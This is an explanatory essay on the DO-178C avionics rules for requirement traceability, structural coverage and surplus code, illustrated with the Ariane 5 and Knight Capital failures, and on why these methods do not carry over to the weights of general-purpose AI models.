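# Unintended functionality in general-purpose AI models and the avionics rules on untraceable code

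## How DO-178C ties code to requirements

Makers of airliner software normally follow a document called DO-178C to satisfy regulators. Under it, engineers write down what the software must do, show that the code does it, and account for any code left over. This approach does not suit a general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. An aircraft maker might install one to summarize maintenance logs, and the same model could also translate Portuguese, write computer programs and give advice on chemistry. Nobody asked for those abilities, and an engineer could not remove them by finding and deleting lines of code. Whether the aviation rules have a sensible counterpart for such a model depends on what the rules require, which is somewhat less than short summaries suggest.

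### Legal standing and assurance levels

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011. The European body EUROCAE issues an equivalent text as ED-12C. The committee that revised the previous edition, DO-178B (1992), had instructions to stay compatible with it where possible. As a result, much of the scheme is more than thirty years old.

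The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, recognises DO-178C in advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with the airworthiness regulations. The circular is not a regulation and applicants do not have to use it, but those who do must follow it in all applicable respects. An FAA list of pending documents (2025) includes a potential revision, AC 20-115E, tied to new RTCA work on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

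DO-178C states its obligations as objectives. It also describes activities for meeting each objective, but an applicant may propose different ones, subject to the regulator's approval. A developer using an unusual technology can therefore argue for a different way to meet the same objective.

How many objectives apply depends on the assurance level, from A to E. A separate system safety assessment assigns the level by working out the worst that could follow if the software misbehaved. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, a guide to the changes between the editions, gives the underlying categories:

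- Level A covers catastrophic failures, which mean multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane.
- Level B covers hazardous ones, with a large loss of safety margin or serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board.
- Level C covers major ones, such as a significant rise in the crew's workload, possibly with injuries.
- Level D covers minor ones. A routine change of flight plan is a typical consequence.
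- Level E software has no effect on safety, and DO-178C sets no objectives for it.

### One requirement, followed down to the code

Engineers start from system requirements, which describe what a whole aircraft system must do, and allocate some of them to software. In AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, high-level requirements define the expected behaviour of the complete software, whatever its internal structure. Low-level requirements define the behaviour of each part in enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them.

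Take an invented case, a warning light for the cargo door.

- System requirement S-7: warn the crew if the cargo door is open during take-off.
- High-level requirement H-21: the software shall turn the door warning on when the cargo door is open and either the engines are at take-off thrust or ground speed is above 40 knots, and shall keep it off otherwise.
- Low-level requirement L-21.1: `warning` shall be ON when `door_open` is true and at least one of `takeoff_thrust` and `fast` is true, and OFF otherwise.

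A second low-level requirement, L-21.2, would define `fast` as a ground speed above 40 knots. The code for L-21.1 is short:

```
warning := OFF;
if door_open and (takeoff_thrust or fast) then
   warning := ON;
end if;
```

A tester, who ideally has not looked at the code, writes a test case from L-21.1. With the door open, the engines at take-off thrust and the speed low, the expected result is ON.

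Traceability means that the developer records the links between all these items. S-7 links to H-21, H-21 to L-21.1, and L-21.1 to both the lines of code and the test case. The test case links to the procedure that runs it, and the procedure to the result. DO-178C leaves the format open, but Pothon points out that the newer text explicitly requires the links to work in both directions. A reviewer can follow them down to check that somebody has implemented and tested every requirement, or up from any line of code to find out why it is there.

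Real traces are more complicated than this one. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, whose company does this work, explained that one high-level requirement often needs several low-level ones, and that one low-level requirement sometimes serves several high-level ones. Auditors kept asking Verocel to explain such links, so its engineers began attaching a written commentary to any link that was not obvious. A trace is an engineer's claim that a piece of code serves a particular purpose, and other people have to be able to follow the reasoning behind it.

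Some requirements do not trace to any higher-level requirement. Suppose the door sensor flickers when the fuselage vibrates, and the software designer decides that the signal must read "open" for 200 milliseconds before the software accepts it. No system requirement mentions a delay, so the designer must record it as a derived requirement. According to an earlier paper by Holloway, reprinted in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study carried out for the FAA, newcomers think this term means a requirement derived from a higher one, when it means a new requirement that does not come from a higher one. Some members of the DO-178C committee tried to change the term and failed. DO-178C also widened the definition slightly, so that a requirement that does trace to a higher one still counts as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher one covers.

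Developers must record why each derived requirement exists and pass the requirement back to the people responsible for system safety. In the door example, the delay gives a pilot a fifth of a second less to abandon the take-off. That may well be harmless, but the software designer is not the right person to decide.

DO-178C depends heavily on this loop back to the safety assessment. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that it reaches a conclusion about safety from premises that are only about correctness. That is generally a bad inference, since a program can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous. It works here on the assumption that a separate process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements, and that any new behaviour goes back to that process as a derived requirement. Code with no requirement behind it can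 therefore produce behaviour that no safety assessor has looked at.

This is probably the best reason to care about untraceable code, though it is partly an inference. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard and its supporting material give reasons for only a handful of objectives. The committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why they were needed, and even less on why an objective applies at one level and not another.

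### Structural coverage

People can make mistakes when they record traces. Structural coverage provides a partly independent check. The developer runs the tests written from the requirements and measures which parts of the code they exercised. If some code never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. DO-178C has separate rules for resolving each case.

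The check works only if the tests come from the requirements. Software tools can read a program and generate inputs that reach every line of it, but Romanski, in the Electronic Design interview, called that approach a violation of DO-178C because it risks testing what the code does rather than what it is supposed to do. It would also fail to find surplus code, because a test generated from an unwanted function would exercise that function and the coverage report would show no gap. The new edition makes explicit that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage, including the robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs.

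DO-178C uses three main measures, each stricter than the one before.

Statement coverage means that the tests have executed every statement at least once. Decision coverage means that the tests have made every decision, such as the whole expression after `if`, come out both true and false, and have used every entry and exit point of the program. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) applies to the individual conditions within a decision (`door_open`, `takeoff_thrust` and `fast` in the example). Each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that it can change the outcome by itself.

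Four tests are enough for the door warning:

| Test | `door_open` | `takeoff_thrust` | `fast` | Expected warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | true | false | ON |
| 2 | false | true | false | OFF |
| 3 | true | false | false | OFF |
| 4 | true | false | true | ON |

Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage, since it runs every line. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage. MC/DC needs all four tests. Only `door_open` changes between tests 1 and 2, and the warning changes with it. The same is true of `takeoff_thrust` between tests 1 and 3, and of `fast` between tests 3 and 4. Three conditions allow eight combinations, so MC/DC needs half of them here. That fraction falls quickly as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations and can need as few as eleven tests.

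Now suppose a programmer has left in a switch that was handy in the workshop, so that the second line reads:

```
if ground_test or (door_open and (takeoff_thrust or fast)) then
```

No requirement mentions `ground_test`, so the tests written from the requirements leave it false. All four tests still pass, and statement and decision coverage are still complete. Of the three coverage measures, only MC/DC exposes the switch, because no test sets it to true. Developers have to apply MC/DC only at level A. A reviewer who compares the code with L-21.1 should also notice the switch.

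Other surplus behaviour escapes all three. Suppose the software stores ground speed in eight bits, so that the value wraps round to zero at 256 knots. The program then treats an aircraft flying at 256 knots as stationary, which nobody asked for, but there is no extra statement or condition for a coverage tool to flag. A robustness test at high speed might find it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) acknowledged this sort of limit in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. They wrote that nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, and that any conclusion short of testing every possible input was risky. They saw this as part of the reason why the industry relies on structural coverage to judge whether it has tested enough. Romanski similarly writes that testing has to stop somewhere, and that the industry agreed on coverage as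 the stopping point.

### Confidence in the absence of unintended functionality

Under section 6.1.d of DO-178C, the purpose of verification is to establish that the executable object code, the compiled program that runs on the aircraft, satisfies the software requirements and "provides confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Cofer (2020) quotes this section in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

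Confidence that software has no unintended functions is weaker than proof, but practitioners often describe the aim more strongly than DO-178C does. Cofer summarises it as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else", and Romanski described coverage as showing that there is no unintended functionality. DO-248C, the companion volume of explanations, more carefully lists one purpose of structural coverage analysis as to "support demonstration of absence of unintended functions". That wording is the better guide, because the code whose speed value wraps round at 256 knots would pass a complete coverage analysis at level A. Holding an AI model to the avionics standard therefore doesn't mean demanding proof that it has no unwanted abilities, since nobody demands that of a flight computer. But the developer of a flight computer can base confidence on traces and coverage,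 and an AI developer would need a substitute for them.

### What applies at each level, and what falls away at level D

The trace and coverage objectives thin out quickly below level A. The table follows the reconstruction by Holloway and Graydon.

| Level | Worst failure | Traces that developers must verify | Structural coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | System requirements to high-level to low-level requirements to source code, plus a check on compiled code that does not trace to source code | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
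| B | Hazardous | System requirements to high-level to low-level requirements to source code | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | Same as level B | Statement |
| D | Minor | System requirements to high-level requirements only | None |
| E | No effect | None | None |

Developers at levels A to C must also show that their tests exercise the data and control links between components. At levels A and B, someone other than the developer must confirm the structural coverage. Level A requires an extra check because compilers and similar tools sometimes add instructions of their own. The applicant must separately verify any that do not trace directly to the source code.

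The big change in what the standard requires is between levels C and D. At level D, the developer writes high-level requirements, traces them to the system requirements, and tests the finished program against them with normal and abnormal inputs. The developer does not have to show the regulator a link from a requirement to a line of code, or measure which lines the tests reached. Under the FAA's 2017 circular, the source code and the design description are not part of the approved design data at this level.

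Pothon explains that DO-178B required level D developers to produce low-level requirements and source code but set almost no objectives for verifying them. The committee resolved this inconsistency by dropping the requirement to produce them. The main benefit was that suppliers of off-the-shelf software, who often refuse to share their source code, no longer had to. However, level D developers must still be able to regenerate their software from an archive, which is hard to do without source code. DO-248C therefore explains that the source code must still exist, even though the applicant does not have to submit it as evidence.

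The rule against untraceable code therefore applies only at levels A to C. A level D component could contain any number of functions that nobody asked for, and no trace or coverage objective would reveal them. If a level D design relies on partitioning, meaning barriers that stop one piece of software from disturbing another, one related objective still requires the developer to show that the barriers work.

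A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its developer trains it on broad data so that it can do many different tasks. Its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training, determine what the network does. The ordinary code that runs the weights is short by comparison, and can be identical for a model that writes good chemistry advice and one that writes nonsense.

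## Dead, extraneous and deactivated code

Under DO-178C, developers must remove dead code at levels A to C, but they may keep a good deal of other code that never runs. How they must handle surplus code depends mostly on why it is there, and DO-178C uses the terms "dead", "extraneous" and "deactivated" to distinguish the cases.

### The three terms

Extraneous code is code, or data, that traces to no system or software requirement.

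Dead code is one kind of extraneous code. It is in the compiled program because of a development error, and it cannot run in any operational configuration of the aircraft's computer.

Deactivated code does trace to a requirement, but its designers meant it never to run, or to run only in certain configurations.

The term "extraneous code" is new in DO-178C. As Pothon explains, the definition of dead code covers only compiled code that cannot run. It excludes surplus code that does run and surplus code that appears in the source files but not in the finished program. "Extraneous code" is a wider term that covers both.

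Take the cargo door warning again, and suppose that the lines setting `fast` look like this:

```
fast := false;
if speed > 40 then
   fast := true;
elsif speed > 60 then
   flash_warning;
end if;
```

The call to `flash_warning` never runs, because any speed above 60 knots is also above 40 and the program takes the earlier branch. No requirement mentions a flashing light, so if the call ends up in the compiled program, it is dead code. Keaton (2010) notes in *Proposed revision of XYQ*, a draft for an international working group on programming languages, that dead code may indicate a coding error. Here, somebody may have wanted the light to flash at high speed and put the two comparisons in the wrong order.

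Now suppose that a programmer who was hunting for a bug added a counter and forgot about it:

```
if door_open then
   open_count := open_count + 1;
end if;
```

The counter is extraneous code, but it isn't dead, because it runs whenever the door is open. If the program runs these lines 20 times a second and keeps the count in a 16-bit integer with a maximum of 32,767, the count overflows after about 27 minutes with the door open. Loading cargo can easily take that long. In a language that checks for overflow, such as Ada, the program then raises an error, and if nothing handles the error, the warning software may stop. Structural coverage would not reveal the counter, because the tests for the door warning already run it. A reviewer would find the counter by trying to trace its line of code to a requirement.

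Finally, suppose the manufacturer also sells a freighter with a second cargo door in the nose. Under requirement H-30, the software must monitor that door on freighters, and a wire in the aircraft's connector sets `freighter` to true.

```
if freighter then
   check_nose_door;
end if;
```

The check never runs on a passenger aircraft but is traceable to H-30, which makes it deactivated code. Manufacturers write software this way so they can maintain one program for several versions of an aircraft.

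Whether code is extraneous depends on the records as well as the code. If somebody deleted H-30 and left the program unchanged, these three lines would become extraneous, although the program would behave as before.

Developers used to get this wrong fairly often. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, says the new definition of deactivated code corrects "numerous misconceptions", and tells reviewers to check that applicants use the term properly. The terms are also used differently outside aviation. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, a handbook page for space projects, treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same.

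### When tests leave code unexercised

Section 6.4.4.3 of DO-178C tells developers what to do when structural coverage analysis turns up code that the tests did not reach. The developer has to find the cause of each gap. There are four possibilities, which NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on coverage, also lists for its own projects:

- A test is missing. The code serves a recorded requirement, but no test exercises it. The developer adds or corrects a test, and may also need to find out why the earlier check of the tests against the requirements missed the problem.
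- A requirement is missing. The code does something the system needs, but nobody wrote the need down. The developer changes the requirements, then writes and runs tests for them.
- The code is extraneous. The developer removes it, analyses the effect of the removal and decides what needs verifying again.
- The code is deactivated. The developer has to show either that it cannot start by accident or that it works in the configurations that use it.

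Adding a missing requirement can also be a loophole. A developer close to a deadline could keep the door counter by writing "the software shall count the cycles during which the door is open". The main safeguard is that this would be a derived requirement, so the people responsible for system safety would see it and could ask why a warning light needs a counter and what happens when the counter is full. The developer should remove the code if they have no good answer.

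DO-178C also extended this analysis to the interfaces between components. Tests might run every line of two components without making one pass a particular piece of data to the other, and the developer has to explain that gap too. According to the FAA, its engineers must check these explanations and the category the developer assigned to each piece of unexercised code.

#### Removing code

Deleting the lines is usually easy, but the developer ran all the earlier tests on a program that contained them. Removing them moves other instructions in memory and can change the program's timing, and another component may have relied on the deleted code. NASA advises developers to check for such dependencies before they delete anything, especially in software that several projects share.

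After deleting the code, the developer has to decide how much to verify again. DO-178B called for developers to plan for this but gave no guidance on how to do it, and Pothon lists this among the omissions that DO-178C corrected. DO-178C still sets no fixed amount of retesting. For the unreachable `flash_warning` call, comparing the compiled program before and after the deletion might justify rerunning only a few tests. For the door counter, the developer would first have to look for anything that reads `open_count`.

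The FAA's non-binding *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes a more formal way of making this decision, called a change impact analysis. The developer starts from an identified release of the software, lists the changes, and works out which requirements, design elements and code they affect, including those that nobody edited. The document specifically mentions changes to configuration data "when activating or deactivating functions", so turning an existing function on or off counts as a change that needs analysis even if the code stays the same.

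#### Keeping code deactivated

DO-178C distinguishes optional code, which runs in some approved configurations, from code that no current product is meant to run.

The nose-door check is optional code. Even though most aircraft will never use it, the developer has to set up the freighter configuration and test the check there, to the coverage required for its assurance level.

Common examples of code that no product is meant to run are unused library functions, leftovers from an older product, and code for a planned feature. The developer uses analysis and testing to show that nothing can start this code inadvertently. In return, as Pothon puts it, the text "opens the door" to developing it at a lower assurance level, lighter verification, or both. The developer must justify a lower level through the system safety assessment and record it in the plan sent to the regulator.

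Section 5.2.4, which is new in DO-178C, covers both kinds of deactivated code. The earlier edition called for design documents to describe how the developer would keep deactivated code from being enabled, but it covered the subject mainly under integration, when most of the program already exists. Pothon says developers should consider it much earlier, starting with the plans, so section 5.2.4 makes it a design task. The developer must design and build a mechanism that stops deactivated functions from harming active ones, and must have evidence that the code is disabled wherever it isn't meant to be used.

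The single wire in the door example might not be enough, because a fault could make a passenger aircraft's computer read `freighter` as true. The program would then check a nose door that does not exist, and might warn the crew about it during take-off. A better design could require two wires to give the same reading, or compare the wire with a separately loaded record of the aircraft type. The developer would then test what happens when the two sources differ.

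Section 5.2.4 also requires developers to develop deactivated code in the same way as the rest of the code. The FAA notes that this was unclear before, and that some developers had assured only the deactivation mechanism. Developing the code normally gives some protection if the mechanism fails, because any code that starts running has at least gone through that process. Where a developer uses the relaxation for code that should never run, there is less of this protection and more depends on the mechanism.

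A long safe service history also provides almost no evidence about a function that was switched off the whole time. DO-178C lets applicants offer a product's service history as evidence, but Pothon lists deactivated code among the things they have to take into account.

### What may stay in the program

Deactivated code is the largest exception to the supposed ban, but there are several others.

DO-178C gives examples of code that people often mistake for dead code, including embedded identifiers, such as part numbers, and defensive checks. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, a page of design guidance for space missions, describes a program in which a function checks its inputs for illegal values but never receives one. The error branch should never run, but deleting it would be a bad idea.

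Extraneous code may also stay in the source files if the developer shows that it is absent from the executable program, for instance because the compiler left it out, and has procedures to keep it out of future releases. A good compiler might well drop the unreachable `flash_warning` call, and the developer could then leave the line in the file. The procedures are presumably necessary because a different compiler setting might bring the call back.

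Code that the compiler adds gets different treatment. When an Ada compiler translates `open_count + 1`, it may produce an addition, along with an overflow check and a jump to an error routine that are not in the source code. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives array-bounds checks and support code from run-time libraries as further examples. Section 6.4.4.2.b contains the extra check for such code at level A. The applicant has to show that the code is correct but does not have to remove it, which would often be impossible. Pothon adds that the check now also covers linkers and any other tools that help generate the executable.

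DO-248C suggests two ways of finding this code. A developer can compile samples of every language construct that the project uses and study the compiler's output. This takes a lot of work, but the results remain valid for later projects with the same compiler, settings and coding rules. The developer can also examine the actual program, which is quicker the first time, but must repeat this after any change to the source or the compiler options. Neither DO-178C nor DO-248C explains how to verify the extra code. Rapita Systems recommends writing derived requirements for it and testing or analysing it against them.

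The strict rule is fairly narrow. It forbids leaving extraneous code in the executable program at levels A to C. A different aviation rule accepts unneeded functions in reused parts if they do no harm.

### Why unneeded code is dangerous

NASA warns that when a space mission inherits software from an older one, the parts it does not need typically go unverified, because a mission has to verify only its own requirements. MITRE's *Dead Code Elimination*, an entry in a catalogue of computer security techniques, adds that somebody could trigger such code, by accident or on purpose. Official investigators have described two expensive failures that show how unneeded code can cause trouble. DO-178C applied to neither system, so any claim about what the standard would have caught is a judgement.

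#### Ariane 5, 1996

On its maiden flight (Flight 501), the European satellite launcher Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software that served no purpose at the time.

The launcher's inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and movements, was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4. Before launch, this system has to align itself by calculating which way is down and which way is north, which makes sense only while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that controllers who halted the countdown in its last few seconds could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once,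 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

As a result, the alignment function ran for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a value related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit integer the software converted it to. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left this one and two others unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed, wrongly in this case, that the three had physical limits or a large safety margin. The specification called for the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical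 software, so it failed the same way, and the launcher lost its guidance.

After lift-off, the alignment function most resembled the door counter, which is extraneous code that runs. It was not dead code, because it ran on every flight, and it was not deactivated code, because nobody had turned it off. The comparison with the door counter is imperfect because Ariane 5 needed the function before lift-off, and the function kept running afterwards because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

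Structural coverage would probably not have exposed the problem, because ordinary tests would have exercised the code. Traceability might have, if a reviewer had followed the links up to the needs of Ariane 5 and noticed that nothing called for alignment in flight. But a reviewer who stopped at the specification for the reference system could have found nothing wrong. The board praised the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents".

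Testing against proper requirements seems to be the better approach. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the reference system, and nobody tested the system with that trajectory. Lions concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. The first recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was closer to deactivating the code than to deleting it. It was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless it is needed.

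#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router flooded the market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

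The router contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the program, "present and callable". The routine filled a customer's order by sending out a series of smaller ones, and it stopped when a counter reached the number of shares ordered. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

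In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. When orders with the flag reached that server on 1 August, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. It sent millions of smaller orders in response to 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

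Power Peg most resembles the kind of deactivated code that should never run, because Knight had used it deliberately and then chose to stop. If Knight no longer had a recorded requirement for it, it would be extraneous code under DO-178C. Either way, it was not dead code in the DO-178C sense, because it could run.

Developers following the avionics rules would have had several chances to catch this. A single flag that another programmer could reuse is a poor deactivation mechanism, and a reviewer applying section 5.2.4 should have questioned it. An analysis of the 2005 change should have shown that Power Peg depended on the counter. The SEC noted that Knight had no written protocol about unused code on its servers, such as a rule to retest it. DO-178C also requires developers to control which version of the software goes into each computer, which should have exposed the wrong version on the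 eighth server.

Knight meant to delete Power Peg, which is the remedy DO-178C prescribes for extraneous code, but it removed the code from only seven of eight servers.

### Four tests for a counterpart

A developer who deals properly with unneeded code has to do four things, though DO-178C does not present them as a checklist. An equivalent process for a general-purpose AI model should have to do the same, at least where the model's function would put it at levels A to C.

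1. Identify the part. An avionics developer can point to the lines that do the unwanted thing and find out what else uses them. Someone who wants a maintenance-log model to stop giving chemistry advice would have to say just as clearly what should go and what should stay.
2. Remove it or lock it. If the developer removes code, the executable no longer contains it. If the developer locks it, there is evidence that it will not start by accident, including when something else has gone wrong. A model that usually declines to use an ability would not meet either standard.
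3. Show that the rest still works. The developer analyses the effect of the change and repeats whatever verification it has undermined. The altered model would have to summarize logs as well as its requirements demand, and the developer would have to test the altered version to find out.
4. Keep it from coming back. Avionics developers need procedures that keep deleted code out of later releases and deactivated code switched off after later changes. An AI developer would need to know that further training, a new version of the model or a change to the surrounding software had not restored the ability.

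## Tracing a neural network's weights to requirements

An avionics developer who wants to identify an unwanted function looks for the lines of code that perform it. A neural network has very few lines to look through. The following program runs a tiny network that could replace the cargo door warning. It receives `door_open`, `takeoff_thrust`, `fast` and `ground_test` as a list `x` of four ones and zeros:

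```
for j in 1 .. 2 loop
   sum := b(j);
   for i in 1 .. 4 loop
      sum := sum + w(j, i) * x(i);
   end loop;
   h(j) := max(sum, 0);
end loop;
warning := h(1) + h(2) > 0.5;
```

Each pass through the outer loop computes one neuron. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant `b(j)`, which training also sets, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The warning comes on if the two activations add up to more than 0.5.

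Suppose the first neuron has weights 2, 1, 1 and 0 and a constant of −2, and every number in the second neuron is zero. With the door open and the engines at take-off thrust, the first neuron's total is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the warning comes on. The total is 0 when only the door input is on, and also when the thrust and speed inputs are both on but the door is shut, so the warning stays off in both cases. The network meets requirement L-21.1.

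A developer can trace this program in the ordinary way. The low-level requirement is to multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, and the code does that. But no line of the program refers to a door. Changing the first constant to −3 would make the warning come on only when the door was open, the engines were at take-off thrust and the aircraft was moving fast, without changing any line of the program.

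### Weights as code or as data

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, classify weights as memory rather than code, because training changes only the values of variables that the code uses. Weights fit well into the DO-178C category of parameter data items, which are sets of data that influence how the software behaves without changing the executable object code, and that the developer manages as separate items. Databases and configuration tables are typical examples of this category.

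Section 6.6 of DO-178C sets specific obligations for this category. A developer may verify the data separately from the program only if tests show that the program correctly handles any data file with the permitted structure and copes with invalid files, and if the developer can verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents. Otherwise, the developer must verify the program and the data together. In either case, the file must contain nothing that the high-level requirements leave undefined, each element must have the correct value, and the verification must cover every element.

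Checking each value is reasonable for a table of runway lengths, since somebody can look up each length. It is also possible for a tiny network, where a reviewer can do the sums, but it makes little sense for one weight among billions. A second training run from a different random starting point would produce different weights and a model that performs about as well, so no single weight has a correct value to check against.

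Classifying the weights as data helps the developer very little. Somebody still has to verify all the behaviour the weights produce, and surplus weights would still count as extraneous code, because the definition of that term includes data.

### Why coverage fails

Suppose training gives the second neuron the weights 0, 0, 0 and 3 and the constant −2. When `ground_test` is 1, that neuron's total is 1 and the warning comes on regardless of the door's state. The neuron has the same effect as the workshop switch in the earlier example.

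The first of the four tests for the door warning, with the door open, the engines at take-off thrust and the speed low, now runs every line of the program. It also covers both outcomes of `max`, because the first neuron's total is positive and the second's is negative. Only the final comparison needs a second test, one that gives OFF, and because that comparison contains a single condition, the two tests also achieve MC/DC. All four tests pass even though the switch is still there. MC/DC exposed the switch in the handwritten program because `ground_test` appeared there as a condition, but in the network the switch is a multiplication by 3.

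Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point about networks in general. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they write that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

Researchers tried to fix the measure by counting neurons instead of lines. The 2017 paper on DeepXplore, a testing tool, proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Others soon added finer versions, including some modelled on MC/DC. The idea works in the tiny network, where the second neuron stays at zero in all four tests. Neuron coverage is therefore only 50%, and a reviewer would ask what that neuron is for.

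This coverage check is easy to defeat, though. If the first neuron's weights are set to 2, 1, 1 and 3 and the second neuron is deleted, the network behaves exactly as before, including the switch, but the tests activate its only neuron, so coverage is complete. Nothing in ordinary training keeps an unwanted function in a separate neuron.

The experimental evidence was also discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage tended to find fewer defects, use less natural inputs and produce more lopsided predictions. Neuron coverage never gained, and probably did not deserve, the standing that MC/DC has in avionics.

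### Traces to training data

Aravantinos and Diehl, then at the Munich research institute fortiss, argued that the difficulty of tracing starts before anybody trains a network. Their example is a high-level requirement that a function shall recognise obstacles in an urban context. DO-178C calls for the developer to refine this into low-level requirements. But if engineers could break down "recognise a pedestrian" into steps precise enough for that, they could program the steps themselves. They use a network because decades of trying to program such steps in computer vision produced worse results. On this view, the low-level requirements are missing because of the kind of function people give to networks, so a better network would not supply them.

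*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describes the same problem using runways as an example. Nobody can write down every way a runway might look in every light and weather, so developers collect millions of images and hope that the data will complete the requirement.

The argument does not apply to every network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Engineers knew how to write the steps for this function, but the algorithm needed too much computation, so they used a compact network instead. A model that summarizes free text is much more like the pedestrian detector.

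Aravantinos and Diehl then looked for something that could do the job of low-level requirements. Training software produces a network's weights from three things, so they proposed tracing to these instead:

- the training dataset;
- the architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the layers;
- the training configuration, including the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong an output is), the random seeds, and the versions of the software and hardware.

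A dataset is hard to trace to a broad requirement. If the requirement is just "urban", every picture in the set traces to that one word, which doesn't justify any particular picture. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a domain coverage model, which divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and trace each picture to a part. A part is too broad to justify anything if too many pictures trace to it, and too narrow if very few do, in which case the developer will never fill all the parts.

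Engineers mostly choose a network's architecture and configuration by trial and error, so the only reason they can give for a choice is that it worked better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl accept this and propose tracing each version of the network to its predecessor and that predecessor's score. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt.

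With these records, a reviewer can find out why a picture is in the dataset, notice that no picture shows a roundabout at night, repeat the training run, or connect a fault to a batch of wrong labels. Aviation regulators have begun to build substitute processes around similar records.

But the records do not account for the weights. In DO-178C, the important link runs from a piece of the implementation up to the reason it exists. Here that link ends at the training run, in which all the data can affect all the weights. Street photographs chosen to teach a network about pedestrians also contain shop signs and number plates, and tracing the dataset perfectly does not show whether the network has learned to distinguish those too. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments Aravantinos and Diehl published after a safety conference rejected their paper, made the related objection that the domain coverage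 model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. Vidot and colleagues similarly conclude that traceability cannot show that such an implementation is complete, and that the usual activities cannot rule out unintended behaviour introduced by training.

Aravantinos and Diehl considered tracing each weight to the data that influenced it most, which software could do automatically. They rejected the idea because nobody in 2018 could interpret the role of a particular neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the link.

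#### A model trained on web text

The proposal works less well for the model that summarizes maintenance logs. Suppose the high-level requirement is to summarize each entry in 50 words without leaving out any reported defect, and the developer trained the model on a very large collection of web pages.

A domain coverage model could include a part called "written English", but most of the training pages would trace to it, which makes it too broad by Aravantinos and Diehl's test. If the parts were instead narrower ones such as "aircraft maintenance" and "workshop abbreviations", most of the collection would not trace to any part, including the recipes, the Portuguese football reports and the chemistry lectures. Under the avionics rule, that would be a reason to remove it. But the model probably summarizes well partly because its training was so broad. A chemistry lecture may have helped it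 handle long technical sentences, and a reviewer cannot tell whether it did by reading the lecture.

The trace to the previous version's score has a different flaw. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, so its score improves when it gets better at predicting chemistry lectures. The record of improvements would then count that ability as justified, even if it was unwanted.

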